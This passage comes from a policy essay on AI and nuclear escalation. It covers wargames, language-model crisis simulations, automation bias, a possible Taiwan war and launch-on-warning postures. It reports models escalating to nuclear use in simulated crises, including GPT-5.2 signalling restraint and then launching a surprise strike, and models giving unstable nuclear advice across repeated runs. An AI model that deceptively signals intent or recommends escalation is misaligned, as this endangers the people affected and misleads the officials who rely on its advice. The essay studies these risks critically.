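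The game's measure of aggression also needs careful interpretation, because Lamparth and colleagues counted foreign intelligence gathering and deterring China as aggressive, although both could be part of a cautious response. By this measure, teams that chose an aggressive option in the first half did so again in the second 94 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for teams that had chosen a de-escalatory one.

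### Does it matter how much players know about a rival's AI?

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is more reassuring. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played the leaders of Green State, whose ally Orange State was in a dispute at sea with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and second-strike capability. Purple's moves followed a script, from a standoff to missile strikes on Orange and then to conventional attacks on Green's airfields, submarine ports, early-warning radars and satellites.

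The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an estimate of how Purple used AI, while the other knew only that Purple used it. CSIS found no significant difference in how the two groups handled the opening crisis or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The organisers varied only what players knew about Purple's AI, not how capable it was or how fast Purple could act, although CSIS sometimes describes the result as a finding about the balance of AI capability.

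With so few players, a large difference could have gone unnoticed. For example, if three of 15 people in one group (20 per cent) and eight of 14 in the other (57 per cent) had expected a nuclear strike, the result would still count as "no significant difference". A standard test (Fisher's exact test) would give a 6 per cent chance of a gap at least this unusual if the groups really thought alike, just above the usual cut-off of 5 per cent. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations but also concludes that AI is as likely to be stabilising as destabilising, which is more than this result can support.

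The only detectable difference between the groups was in how they responded to Purple's attacks on Green. Players who knew little about Purple's AI hit back harder, though still with conventional weapons. They hoped that a strong blow would end the fighting and make up for their poor intelligence. The better-informed players made limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Knowing little about a rival's AI therefore made these players more aggressive, but it did not measurably increase their fear of nuclear war.

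The two groups of players also chose different targets, though the difference was not significant. Those who knew about Purple's AI wanted to disrupt its decision-making systems, partly to slow the crisis and give people time to respond, while those who didn't know about the AI preferred to destroy weapons that could be used in retaliation. A nuclear-armed rival could reasonably take either kind of attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it. Some players also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with old information, which would make their advice worse.

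In the opening round, both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple but feared that its warning software would wrongly classify the extra aircraft as preparation for war. They sent the aircraft anyway and relied on diplomats to explain the flights. Experienced officials recognised without prompting that precautions can look like threats.

The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, also found little sign that AI by itself changes how officials think about nuclear weapons. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, describes a closed workshop in Washington where policy experts and scholars ranked possible responses to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They ranked diplomacy and electronic warfare first, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered using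 a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics highly escalatory and politically unacceptable. Kunertova concludes that leaders care about the target, the damage and the casualties, not about whether the attacker used AI.

That is plausible, and it fits with how the Hoover teams were more interested in China's behaviour than in the machine's accuracy. But a ranking of responses to AI-enabled drones can't show how the same people would have responded to an attack by piloted ones. The participants also had time to discuss an imaginary attack, and they might choose differently if they had ten minutes to decide and NATO soldiers were dying.

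### Language models as national leaders

Games with human players are expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games in which models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides publicly announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

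At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In 76 per cent of the games, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

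All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme nuclear options, but a rule meant to imitate accidents replaced them with all-out war. The rule affected 86 per cent of the games, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. This design tests misread signals, but Payne did not run the same games without accidents to measure their effect.

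Deadlines seemed to matter most. In games with no announced time limit, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. A final turn makes waiting worse for the losing side. In Ellsberg's calculation, it increases *c*, the loss a government expects if there is no war, which lowers the threshold for striking first.

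The deadline limited the number of turns left to change the outcome, but it did not give the models less time to think about each move, so it differs from machine speed. It is more like a government's belief that it must act this month or lose its chance than an officer's need to judge a radar track in two minutes. The games with deadlines also had different stories, involving threats such as the fall of a regime, and Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

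Surprise in these games often came from misplaced confidence. In one game, GPT-5.2 had behaved cautiously for 18 turns, often threatening more than it carried out. Gemini predicted another conventional move for the last possible turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack. Schelling worried about governments overestimating the chance of attack, whereas here Gemini underestimated it. In another game, Claude described how each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a first strike, and chose to de-escalate. Both kinds of reasoning appeared in the same tournament, so neither can be treated as typical of AI systems in a crisis.

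League and Dawson put AI players into a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, expecting a similar run of nuclear attacks. The players avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after that side received an explicit instruction to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the aim of the game, rather than a fixed tendency in the models, may explain the escalation.

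They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that this can't settle the matter. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's picked from a list, and a list of 30 options with many nuclear ones may make nuclear use seem normal. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer another explanation, that models learn from writing about strategy that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. The explanations are compatible, since an aggressive goal could bring out habits learned from aggressive texts.

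The Hoover researchers had also given GPT-3.5, an older model, the president's priorities, which began with protecting American lives and ended with avoiding escalation. These instructions made the model more likely to fire on the Chinese boats. A human official might make the same choice, but the result shows that an order meant to protect people can also lead to a first shot.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

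Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, instead asked models single questions. Jensen and one of his co-authors had also worked on the CSIS games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added a sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. They put every version to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

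In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Each model's rate for recommending use was below 2 per cent. These rates look far lower than Payne's, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the gap arises because these rates are per answer and Payne's are per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players deciding each turn, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. With a 9 per cent chance per decision, 95 per cent of games would.

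The rest of the gap probably comes from how the games develop. A player who has just lost territory or suffered a nuclear attack faces a harder choice than a model answering a single question. But a model in a long game may also treat nuclear use as one more way to win, because its choices have no effect outside the game. Neither study can show which effect is larger.

The models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on the added sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may not be bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. Adding the sentences raised the rate of nuclear choices significantly for three models, by up to eight percentage points. The scenarios did not test the effect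 of giving the adviser less time.

The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, reordering the options each time, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once might never learn that the model could also give the opposite advice, and an officer who wanted a particular answer could keep asking until the model gave it.

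Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to human experts, so we don't know whether officials would have recommended fewer nuclear threats or been more consistent. The Hoover study did compare models with human teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of 21 possible actions about as often as the teams did, but the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only 10 and 9. Telling the models to play strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not change the results significantly. All three models are now old, but a more capable model does not necessarily imitate a human leader better, let alone a particular one.

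### Human leaders with AI advice

Governments have good reasons not to let a language model make nuclear decisions, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues. They are more likely to use one for advice. Keating mentions that the top American general in South Korea has said he regularly consults ChatGPT on command decisions.

Most studies of models have the model replace the leader instead of advising one. In the wargame described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), held at George Mason University in December 2023, a human council and an AI council also played separately against the same human team, which played China. Such a design can show that people and software decide differently, but not what happens when people see the software's recommendation and have to accept or reject it.

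The effect of an AI model's advice depends on how often leaders follow it. Suppose a leader acting alone would threaten nuclear use in 2 per cent of crises, and the model recommends doing so in 20 per cent. If the leader follows the model one time in ten and otherwise decides as before, the overall rate is (0.1 × 20) + (0.9 × 2) = 3.8 per cent, nearly double. If the leader follows it half the time, the rate is 11 per cent. A model that recommended threats in fewer than 2 per cent of crises would lower the rate, so relying on AI can reduce the danger as well as increase it.

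Psychologists have measured this kind of reliance in students, though not in presidents. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Half the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same problems. When the aid recommended a step that the gauges showed to be wrong, its users took that step about two-thirds of the time.

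If the software misses an attack, a warning officer may stop looking for one, and if it reports an attack that is not happening, the officer may ignore a radar screen that shows nothing. Adding a second officer may not help much, since a later experiment by Skitka and her colleagues found that crews of two made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow the computer's bad instructions, but no better at noticing what it had missed.

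These were low-stakes tasks with simple aids, and a general deciding whether to start a war would probably check more carefully than a student in a laboratory. Higher stakes could also make people distrust a machine that is right. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both excessive trust and distrust of machines in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after seeing advice from a person or an AI system.

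People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. An officer who has taken a short course on AI might therefore be a worse judge of its advice than one who has taken none. The study doesn't prove this, because it compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone. Its participants were also members of the public, not officers who had spent years watching the same system succeed and fail.

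*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report about a real incident in spring 2026, when an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship.

### Has any game tested speed by itself?

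In these studies, three other things tend to change along with speed: whether the machine makes errors, whether it acts without permission, and whether the other side misunderstands what it does. A commander can fix some of these problems without slowing the machine, for example by requiring approval before it fires. The table shows why a government can't use any of the studies to estimate how much danger would remain after such fixes.

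| Study | What differed between games or questions | Why it does not isolate speed |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Players chose how much autonomy to allow | Machines with more freedom also reacted faster |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Stated accuracy, crew training and China's response | Faster fire came only with full autonomy, and every game included the misfire |
| CSIS | Whether players knew how the rival used AI | No rival was faster than another |
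| Kunertova | Possible responses to one drone attack | Participants did not compare it with a slower attack |
| Payne | Models, scenarios and deadlines | Deadlines limited the number of turns, not thinking time |
| League and Dawson | Weapons and one side's goal | Nobody changed the time available |
| Jensen and colleagues | The state advised and added sentences | Each question stood alone, with no clock |

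The games' results therefore disagree less than they seem to. RAND observed what happened after players gave machines permission to act, whereas CSIS asked people how they would respond while they still controlled every decision. Escalation in the RAND game is consistent with calm in the CSIS game, because a person can be careful about nuclear weapons and still set a defence system to fire too easily. Payne's models had aims and final turns that encouraged them to win, while League and Dawson's first players set their own agendas.

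A direct test would give some teams an hour to decide and others five minutes, while keeping the accuracy of the warning, the rules for firing and the opponent's moves the same. Researchers should ask each team how likely it thinks an attack is and what it would do. A second pair of games could add false alarms to see whether they are more dangerous when teams have less time to decide.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If 20 per cent of teams given an hour and 40 per cent of teams given five minutes would strike first, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With teams the size of Hoover's, that means more than 700 experts, over three times as many as Hoover used. Language models could play thousands of games at little cost, as Payne suggests, but researchers would first have to show that a shorter deadline affects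 a model's judgement the way fear and haste affect a person's.

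## A war over Taiwan: conventional speed and nuclear launch decisions

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States has long avoided saying whether it would fight for the island. If it did, two nuclear powers would face each other with fast, networked targeting on both sides. The sequence that analysts fear most does not require either government to want a nuclear war:

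1. Sensors detect a Chinese military build-up, and warning software on both sides begins to flag the other's moves.
2. China opens the war by attacking satellites, data networks, radars and bases.
3. American and Taiwanese forces sink much of the invasion fleet and strike the missile launchers, radars and command posts on the mainland that support it.
4. Some of those targets also serve China's nuclear forces, or Chinese leaders fear that the nuclear forces are next.
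5. Beijing prepares to launch on warning, lets commanders fire without a further order, or uses a nuclear weapon to stop the war.

The sequence could stop at any step. If steps 2 to 5 each had an even chance of following the one before, a build-up would lead to the last step about 6 per cent of the time, which is still alarming for a nuclear crisis.

In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson sketches how the sequence might begin. A surveillance system detects unusual fleet movements near a strait, combines satellite and radar data, and warns that a missile launch may be imminent. Other software moves missile defences and lists targets for a pre-emptive strike. Within minutes, leaders have a briefing with confidence scores and recommended responses, but they still don't know what the other side intends.

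### Drones in the Taiwan Strait

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted "to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Drones would harass the Chinese fleet and give other forces time to arrive. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) reports that his command had already used the word in August 2023.

Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, argue that the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States. Small, cheap drones have short ranges, so American forces based outside Taiwan would need larger, more expensive ones and could afford fewer. Pettyjohn and Campbell's version has four layers. The crossing times below assume a ship moving at 20 knots (37 km/h).

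| Distance from Taiwan's coast | Main weapons | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Long-range drones in the air, on the surface and under water | 65 minutes |
| 40 to 5 km | Sea mines and one-way attack drones | 57 minutes |
| 5 km to the shore | Short-range drones attacking ships within sight | 8 minutes |
| The beaches | Short-range drones | |

A fleet that takes two hours to cross the defended zone gives an officer time to approve an attack, so the number of drones matters more than how quickly software can assign them. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that China's navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy, so the Chinese ships would have to make many trips. If the defenders sank 10 per cent of the remaining landing craft on each inbound trip, the original fleet could eventually land about 171,000 troops. At 30 per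 cent, it would land only about 44,000, however many trips it made. Civilian ships would add to both totals.

Jamming could make the software more important, because a drone that loses contact with its operator has to follow a planned route or choose its own target. China intends to use civilian vessels to supply its troops, which would make choosing a target harder. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a speaker who says the Pentagon is combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its own weapons directive "was not designed to contemplate".

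### How much of the hellscape exists?

The Pentagon's main effort to buy such drones, the Replicator initiative, began in 2023. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that its progress stalled, its funding was uncertain, and the Pentagon dissolved it into a new drone group, DAWG, in late 2025. A history from the Belfer Center argues that the core of Replicator survived. When a reporter asked Paparo about it that December, he said, "It's alive."

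DAWG, whose systems are classified, received about $226 million for 2026, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027. But Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* (2026) reports that all but $1 billion of the request depended on a separate budget bill that Congress seemed increasingly unlikely to pass. According to Task & Purpose, the $54.6 billion would also pay for uncrewed systems across the whole military, so it is a poor measure of what would be available near Taiwan.

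Other parts have moved faster. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a September competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Small drones would be little use in the strait, though, unless they were already on or near Taiwan. Later that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command was still taking shape in December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the next tasks for its organisers.

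Taiwan has received around 2,000 American Altius-600 attack drones, which can fly about 160 km with a four-kilogram warhead. Its troops first used them against targets at sea in June 2026, according to *Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets* (Lariosa, 2026). Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to have tens of thousands of drones and much more demanding training.

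Chinese officials have mocked the plan. A defence ministry spokesman said its supporters "should prepare to burn in hell". Easton finds that many Chinese military experts nevertheless respect the idea, though some regard it as a ploy to weaken Beijing's resolve. To counter it, they propose lasers on ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. A defence that relies on stored drones and data links gives China a reason to attack both early.

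### China's plans for "intelligentized" warfare

China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese strategists call warfare "intelligentized" when AI is used in command, intelligence and planning as well as in weapons. A US Army paper, *China Accelerates Modernization* (2025), describes this as a foundation of Xi Jinping's goal of a "world-class" military by 2035. Watson explains that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to understand a situation and act on it before its opponent can organise a response.

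The PLA plans to use the same technology to break an opponent's kill chain. AI Frontiers describes decision aids for rapid attacks on sensors and command links, drone swarms that overwhelm defences, and a network that combines data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Nazir and Imtiaz cite a February 2026 analysis by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, that also found AI in Chinese warship management systems, as well as language models that assess threats.

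Pettyjohn and Campbell expect an invasion to begin in space and cyberspace. China would blind Taiwan's satellites, cut its digital networks and jam navigation, then launch thousands of air and missile strikes on aircraft, ships, launchers, radars and headquarters. This conventional first strike would be intended to make the landing possible.

A Chinese attack might extend to American forces. INSS's *Taming the Hegemon*, a study from a US defence university, reports that the PLA already expects the United States to intervene. If Chinese commanders are sure of that, waiting only gives American ships and aircraft time to disperse. But attacking them would remove any chance of Washington staying out. INSS also notes that the PLA doubts it could seize Taiwan before the United States responded, partly because an invasion would give strategic warning.

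American commanders face a similar temptation. Henley (2021) told a congressional commission that China's air defences in the south-east were the military centre of gravity of a Taiwan war, and that the US could win if it disabled them but probably not otherwise. Each side would thus have powerful but vulnerable networks and good reasons to strike the other's first, the combination that worried Ellsberg in the 1950s.

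### Missiles and networks with two jobs

The clearest example of Chinese entanglement is the DF-26, a mobile missile that can fly about 4,000 km and carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. China would want to fire conventional DF-26s at Guam and at American ships, so American commanders would want to destroy the launchers. But they couldn't tell from a satellite photograph of a launcher which kind of warhead its missile carried.

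Suppose that 20 of 100 launchers carry nuclear warheads and that nobody outside China knows which. An attacker who destroys ten at random has only about a one-in-ten chance of avoiding all the nuclear ones. Better tracking, discussed in connection with the hunt in Iran, would help the attacker hit more launchers but not identify the nuclear ones. China would see its nuclear force shrinking and would not know whether the United States intended this. An American officer also could not be sure whether a DF-26 heading for Guam was nuclear.

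Command networks raise the same difficulty. China's Rocket Force runs both nuclear and conventional missiles, but the extent to which they share communications is not public. Naval transmitters that send orders to attack submarines may also serve missile submarines. Radars that guide air defence in a conventional war may also help Beijing confirm a nuclear attack. Some American satellites that warn of nuclear missiles also track conventional ones, so a Chinese attack on them could alarm Washington. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* identifies anti-satellite weapons as especially dangerous where nuclear and conventional warning systems overlap.

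Automated planning could make the overlap worse. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute imagines that a conventionally armed long-range American missile fails to launch against a Chinese target, and battle-management software reassigns the strike to a submarine near the coast. He says this could cut China's time to assess the attack from minutes to seconds. "Seconds" is probably an exaggeration, since even a nearby missile needs some minutes to reach most inland targets. But a program that ranks weapons by speed and chance of a hit may well choose the one that looks most like the start of a nuclear strike, unless it has been programmed to avoid that.

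The United States could avoid some of these risks by not striking certain targets. China's three large missile silo fields are more than 2,000 km from Taiwan, and the United States could attack the invasion fleet without striking them. Sparing the DF-26 launchers would be harder, because it would leave Guam and U.S. ships exposed.

### Why a losing state might loosen its controls

A government expecting a long war has time to move its leaders, repair broken links and put off nuclear decisions, but one that expects to lose its command network in an hour has to decide beforehand what its missile crews should do when the orders stop. Horowitz fears that the second situation could lead governments to adopt launch on warning or "pre-delegation", meaning advance authority for commanders to fire.

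Launch on warning keeps the decision with the national leader but leaves only minutes to make it. Pre-delegation removes the need for a message from the capital, so an attack on the leadership no longer prevents retaliation, but it gives more people the power to launch. If 20 commanders each had a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one doing so would be 18 per cent.

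The Soviet Union may have built a mixture of the two, called Perimeter. According to most accounts that Horowitz reviews, the system would monitor for signs of a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Historians disagree about whether the Soviets fully deployed it.

China would probably prefer launch on warning to pre-delegation. According to AI Frontiers, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. A party that reserves this power for its leader will be reluctant to give it to a brigade commander. But this arrangement also means an enemy would gain a great deal by killing the chairman or cutting his communications with the nuclear forces. Chinese leaders watched the United States and Israel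 kill Iran's supreme leader on the first day of a war.

### China's move toward launch on warning

China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most warheads apart from their missiles. It planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later. *The Science of Military Strategy* (2013), a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, says that China could fire after confirming that an enemy had launched nuclear missiles but before they exploded, and that this would be consistent with the pledge. A 2015 government white paper on military strategy listed better early warning and rapid reaction among the aims for the nuclear force.

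China has since been building the equipment it would need to launch its missiles before incoming ones land. In 2019 President Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system. The Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power estimated that China had probably put missiles in more than 100 of its new silos, and that its infrared satellites could detect a launch within about 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three or four minutes. If sending and carrying out a launch order takes another five minutes, Chinese leaders would have about 21 minutes to decide when a missile's flight lasts half an hour, and about six when a submarine-launched missile arrives in 15 minutes.

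Silos make launch on warning attractive because their locations are known. In the CSIS estimate of an American nuclear strike on China, at most two or three missiles in silos survived, so most of the new silo-based missiles would be useful to Beijing only if it launched them before they were hit. China may instead have built the silos to absorb American warheads, and may rely on its mobile launchers to retaliate. Its satellites and silos show that it is acquiring the ability to launch on warning, but not that it has a standing order to do so, and Beijing has not announced such a policy.

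Depending on this system would be risky in a conventional war. Chinese infrared satellites would quickly detect the launch of the US Army's Dark Eagle, a conventional missile that glides and manoeuvres at high speed. But AI Frontiers argues that radars detect such weapons late, which could cut decision time to less than ten minutes. Chinese leaders might then lack the radar confirmation that helps them judge confidently whether an alarm is false.

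### What if the United States won quickly?

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told the journalist Joshua Keating that if American forces used AI well enough to win a war over Taiwan quickly, it "puts pressure on the Chinese to use nuclear weapons right away". In this scenario, the battlefield success that usually justifies faster weapons would itself raise the risk of nuclear use.

In the extended version of Ellsberg's formula, defeat raises *c*, the loss a government expects if it holds back and is not struck. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs China 90 and being struck first costs it 100. When *c* is zero, China does better by striking first only if it puts the probability of an American nuclear attack above 0.90. When *c* is 85, that threshold falls to 0.33. If *c* is greater than 90, using nuclear weapons looks better even if Beijing sees no chance of an American nuclear attack.

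Chinese leaders would launch a full-scale nuclear attack only if they thought losing Taiwan was worse than the destruction of Chinese cities, which is hard to imagine unless they also expected to lose power. The consequences of a single nuclear explosion at sea could look less severe to them if they believed Washington would stop fighting rather than respond in kind. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, reports that in AI simulations and tabletop exercises nuclear use was most plausible when losses were "critical but not existential". It was usually limited and seldom brought a clear victory. China's no-first-use pledge would make using nuclear weapons first politically damaging, but nobody knows how well the pledge would hold during a humiliating defeat.

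But Acton's premise may be wrong. Henley argued that even defeating the landing or destroying China's navy and air force would not end the war, because China could continue to blockade Taiwan. The war in Iran also showed that a high rate of strikes is a poor predictor of a settlement. In a June essay, Scharre (2026) doubts that the United States will have an advantage in drones and AI, since both are spreading to its rivals. American leaders might then be the ones quickly losing ships and bases, and the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

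A slow American victory could also push Beijing toward nuclear use, but it would leave more time to negotiate. The riskiest outcome may be a fast victory that depends on strikes deep inside China. If Taiwan's drones stopped the invasion fleet near the beaches, China would suffer a terrible defeat, but its government, air defences and nuclear forces would remain intact.

### "Flash war" and the crash of 2010

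Scharre calls the military equivalent of the 2010 stock market crash a "flash war". According to American regulators, the crash happened after an investment company used a program to sell futures contracts worth $4.1 billion at a rate tied to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed programs bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

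Military systems could form a similar loop if each side's automatic reply is larger than the action it answers. If every reply is one and a half times as large as the action before it, the tenth is about 58 times the first attack, whereas if every reply is half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first attack. The speed of the replies doesn't change these figures, but if they come once a minute rather than once a day, leaders have ten minutes instead of ten days to intervene before the tenth.

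The comparison with the 2010 flash crash fails in several ways. A trading program can sell thousands of contracts in seconds, but an Altius drone might need an hour to cross the strait, and a navy has a limited number of missiles. Cyberattacks, jamming and ships' close-range defences are more like trading, because software can carry them out almost immediately. The programs in 2010 also had permission to trade, whereas no known nuclear force lets software alone order a launch. A flash war would more likely begin with an hour of conventional fighting that nobody chose, after which frightened leaders would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

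The market had safeguards that a war would lack. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. No outside authority could pause a war over Taiwan or undo its strikes, so the analogy understates the danger in this respect.

### Control, planning and deterrence

Horowitz doubts that rapid defeat would catch nuclear states' planners unprepared, because these states have always considered how they might lose a conventional war. Armed forces are also reluctant to hand nuclear decisions over to AI, which favours restraint. AI Frontiers reports that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the PLA found no project on nuclear decisions.

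Planning for defeat offers limited reassurance, because the plan may be to use nuclear weapons, as NATO's was during the Cold War. The absence of nuclear projects from published requests is also weak evidence, since China would probably keep them secret. The argument about control is stronger because it makes an automatic launch unlikely. Xi also affirmed human control over nuclear use in a 2024 statement with President Biden. But the argument does little to rule out launch on warning, because a human leader would still make the decision, with six minutes to respond to a display showing incoming missiles.

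A better argument is that drones could prevent the war from starting by convincing Beijing that a landing would fail. Paparo believes drones are shifting the advantage from aggressors to defenders (Breaking Defense, 2025), and an American diplomat has urged Taiwan to build a "hornet's nest" of them (Blanchard, 2026).

A Taiwanese drone with a range of 160 km can sink a landing craft but cannot reach a Chinese missile silo, so it strengthens the defence without threatening China's ability to retaliate. American forces operating from distant bases would need long-range systems, which could also hit targets on the mainland. Taiwan's version of the hellscape therefore looks safer than Paparo's, provided the drones are hidden and scattered well enough to survive China's opening strikes. Neither version would do much against a blockade.

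### An Australian proposal for disarming without nuclear weapons

Some people hope that fast conventional strikes could replace nuclear deterrence. In one proposal, summarized on the Royal Australian Air Force's website, AI would help a state carry out a "non-nuclear disarming strike" that crippled an enemy's ability to wage war, and two rivals with this power would deter each other through "mutually assured debilitation". The summary seems to come from *Imagining Deterrence Without Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a commentary in The Strategist that makes the argument more fully, so it is probably not official Australian policy.

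The Strategist describes a scenario in which drones and missiles disable leadership posts, communications and supply lines within minutes. Such a strike would be attractive because it would kill far fewer people than a nuclear one. But it would encourage pre-emption, because whoever struck first could paralyse the other side.

The proposal's partial answer is to hide drones in advance so that they survive and strike back. A rival would have to believe the drones existed without knowing where they were. Even then, a nuclear-armed state that lost its conventional forces could respond with nuclear weapons, and the targets on The Strategist's list include the communications its leaders would need to control those weapons. The commentary acknowledges that such capabilities might lower the threshold for starting a conflict. They would be more useful to a state without nuclear weapons than as a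 substitute for a nuclear rival's deterrent.

### Does confidence make automation safer?

Horowitz argues that confidence in a second strike discourages dangerous uses of AI. A state whose submarines can survive an attack gains little from software that reacts a few minutes sooner and can avoid the risk of a malfunction, but a state that fears losing everything in the first hour may accept that risk. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

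The evidence is mixed. American officials have been unenthusiastic about putting AI into nuclear decisions, and in 2016 the head of the Air Force's nuclear bombers wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. Both positions fit the thesis, but Russia fits it less well. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, with missiles on submarines and trucks, yet it has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz explains this by Russia's conventional weakness, which makes it more dependent on nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but adding a second cause makes the thesis harder to disprove.

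Horowitz also suggests that authoritarian rulers may automate because they distrust their soldiers. Since Russia, China and North Korea are all authoritarian, a simple comparison with the United States, Britain and France could not separate the effect of distrust from that of fear of a disarming strike. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so there are few other cases to compare. The Arms Control Association reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all adding AI to nuclear command-and-control systems, but this counts against Horowitz only if the uses are dangerous, such as transferring launch authority to a program rather than using it to check a sensor for faults.

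A fair test of the thesis would have to judge a state's confidence from evidence other than its automation, such as how many submarines it keeps at sea and how many of its weapons could survive an attack. Researchers would then look for fewer people checking warnings, software that can release weapons, or launch authority that passes to commanders when communications fail. The thesis would gain support if insecure states made these changes first and reversed them after their forces became safer. Evidence against it would include the United States removing people from its warning system while its submarines remained secure, or Pakistan having the technology for many years and choosing not to use it.

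China may be the best test of Horowitz's argument, because its government and command structure are likely to change less than its forces. If he is right, more mobile launchers and quieter submarines should make Beijing less interested in risky automation. So far, China has moved toward launch on warning as its arsenal has grown. Confidence that enough missiles would survive might matter less than Horowitz thinks, or Chinese leaders might still lack that confidence. Only if the second explanation is right should we expect them to relax the posture once more of their submarines can stay hidden at sea.

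## Human-control pledges and proposed agreements on military AI

Several leaders have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Such promises can be made far more quickly than a navy can build a submarine that can stay hidden, but they leave every missile and sensor in place, so they barely change *a* and *b*, the losses from striking first and from being struck. They might lower *p*, the chance a government assigns to an attack, if its rival's promises are believable. Their value also depends on which danger they address: a more effective first strike, a false alarm, an accident between armed forces, or pressure to launch early.

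### The Biden–Xi statement and American policy

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty, and nothing obliges President Trump to honour the agreement. Their statement also doesn't define control or provide for inspections.

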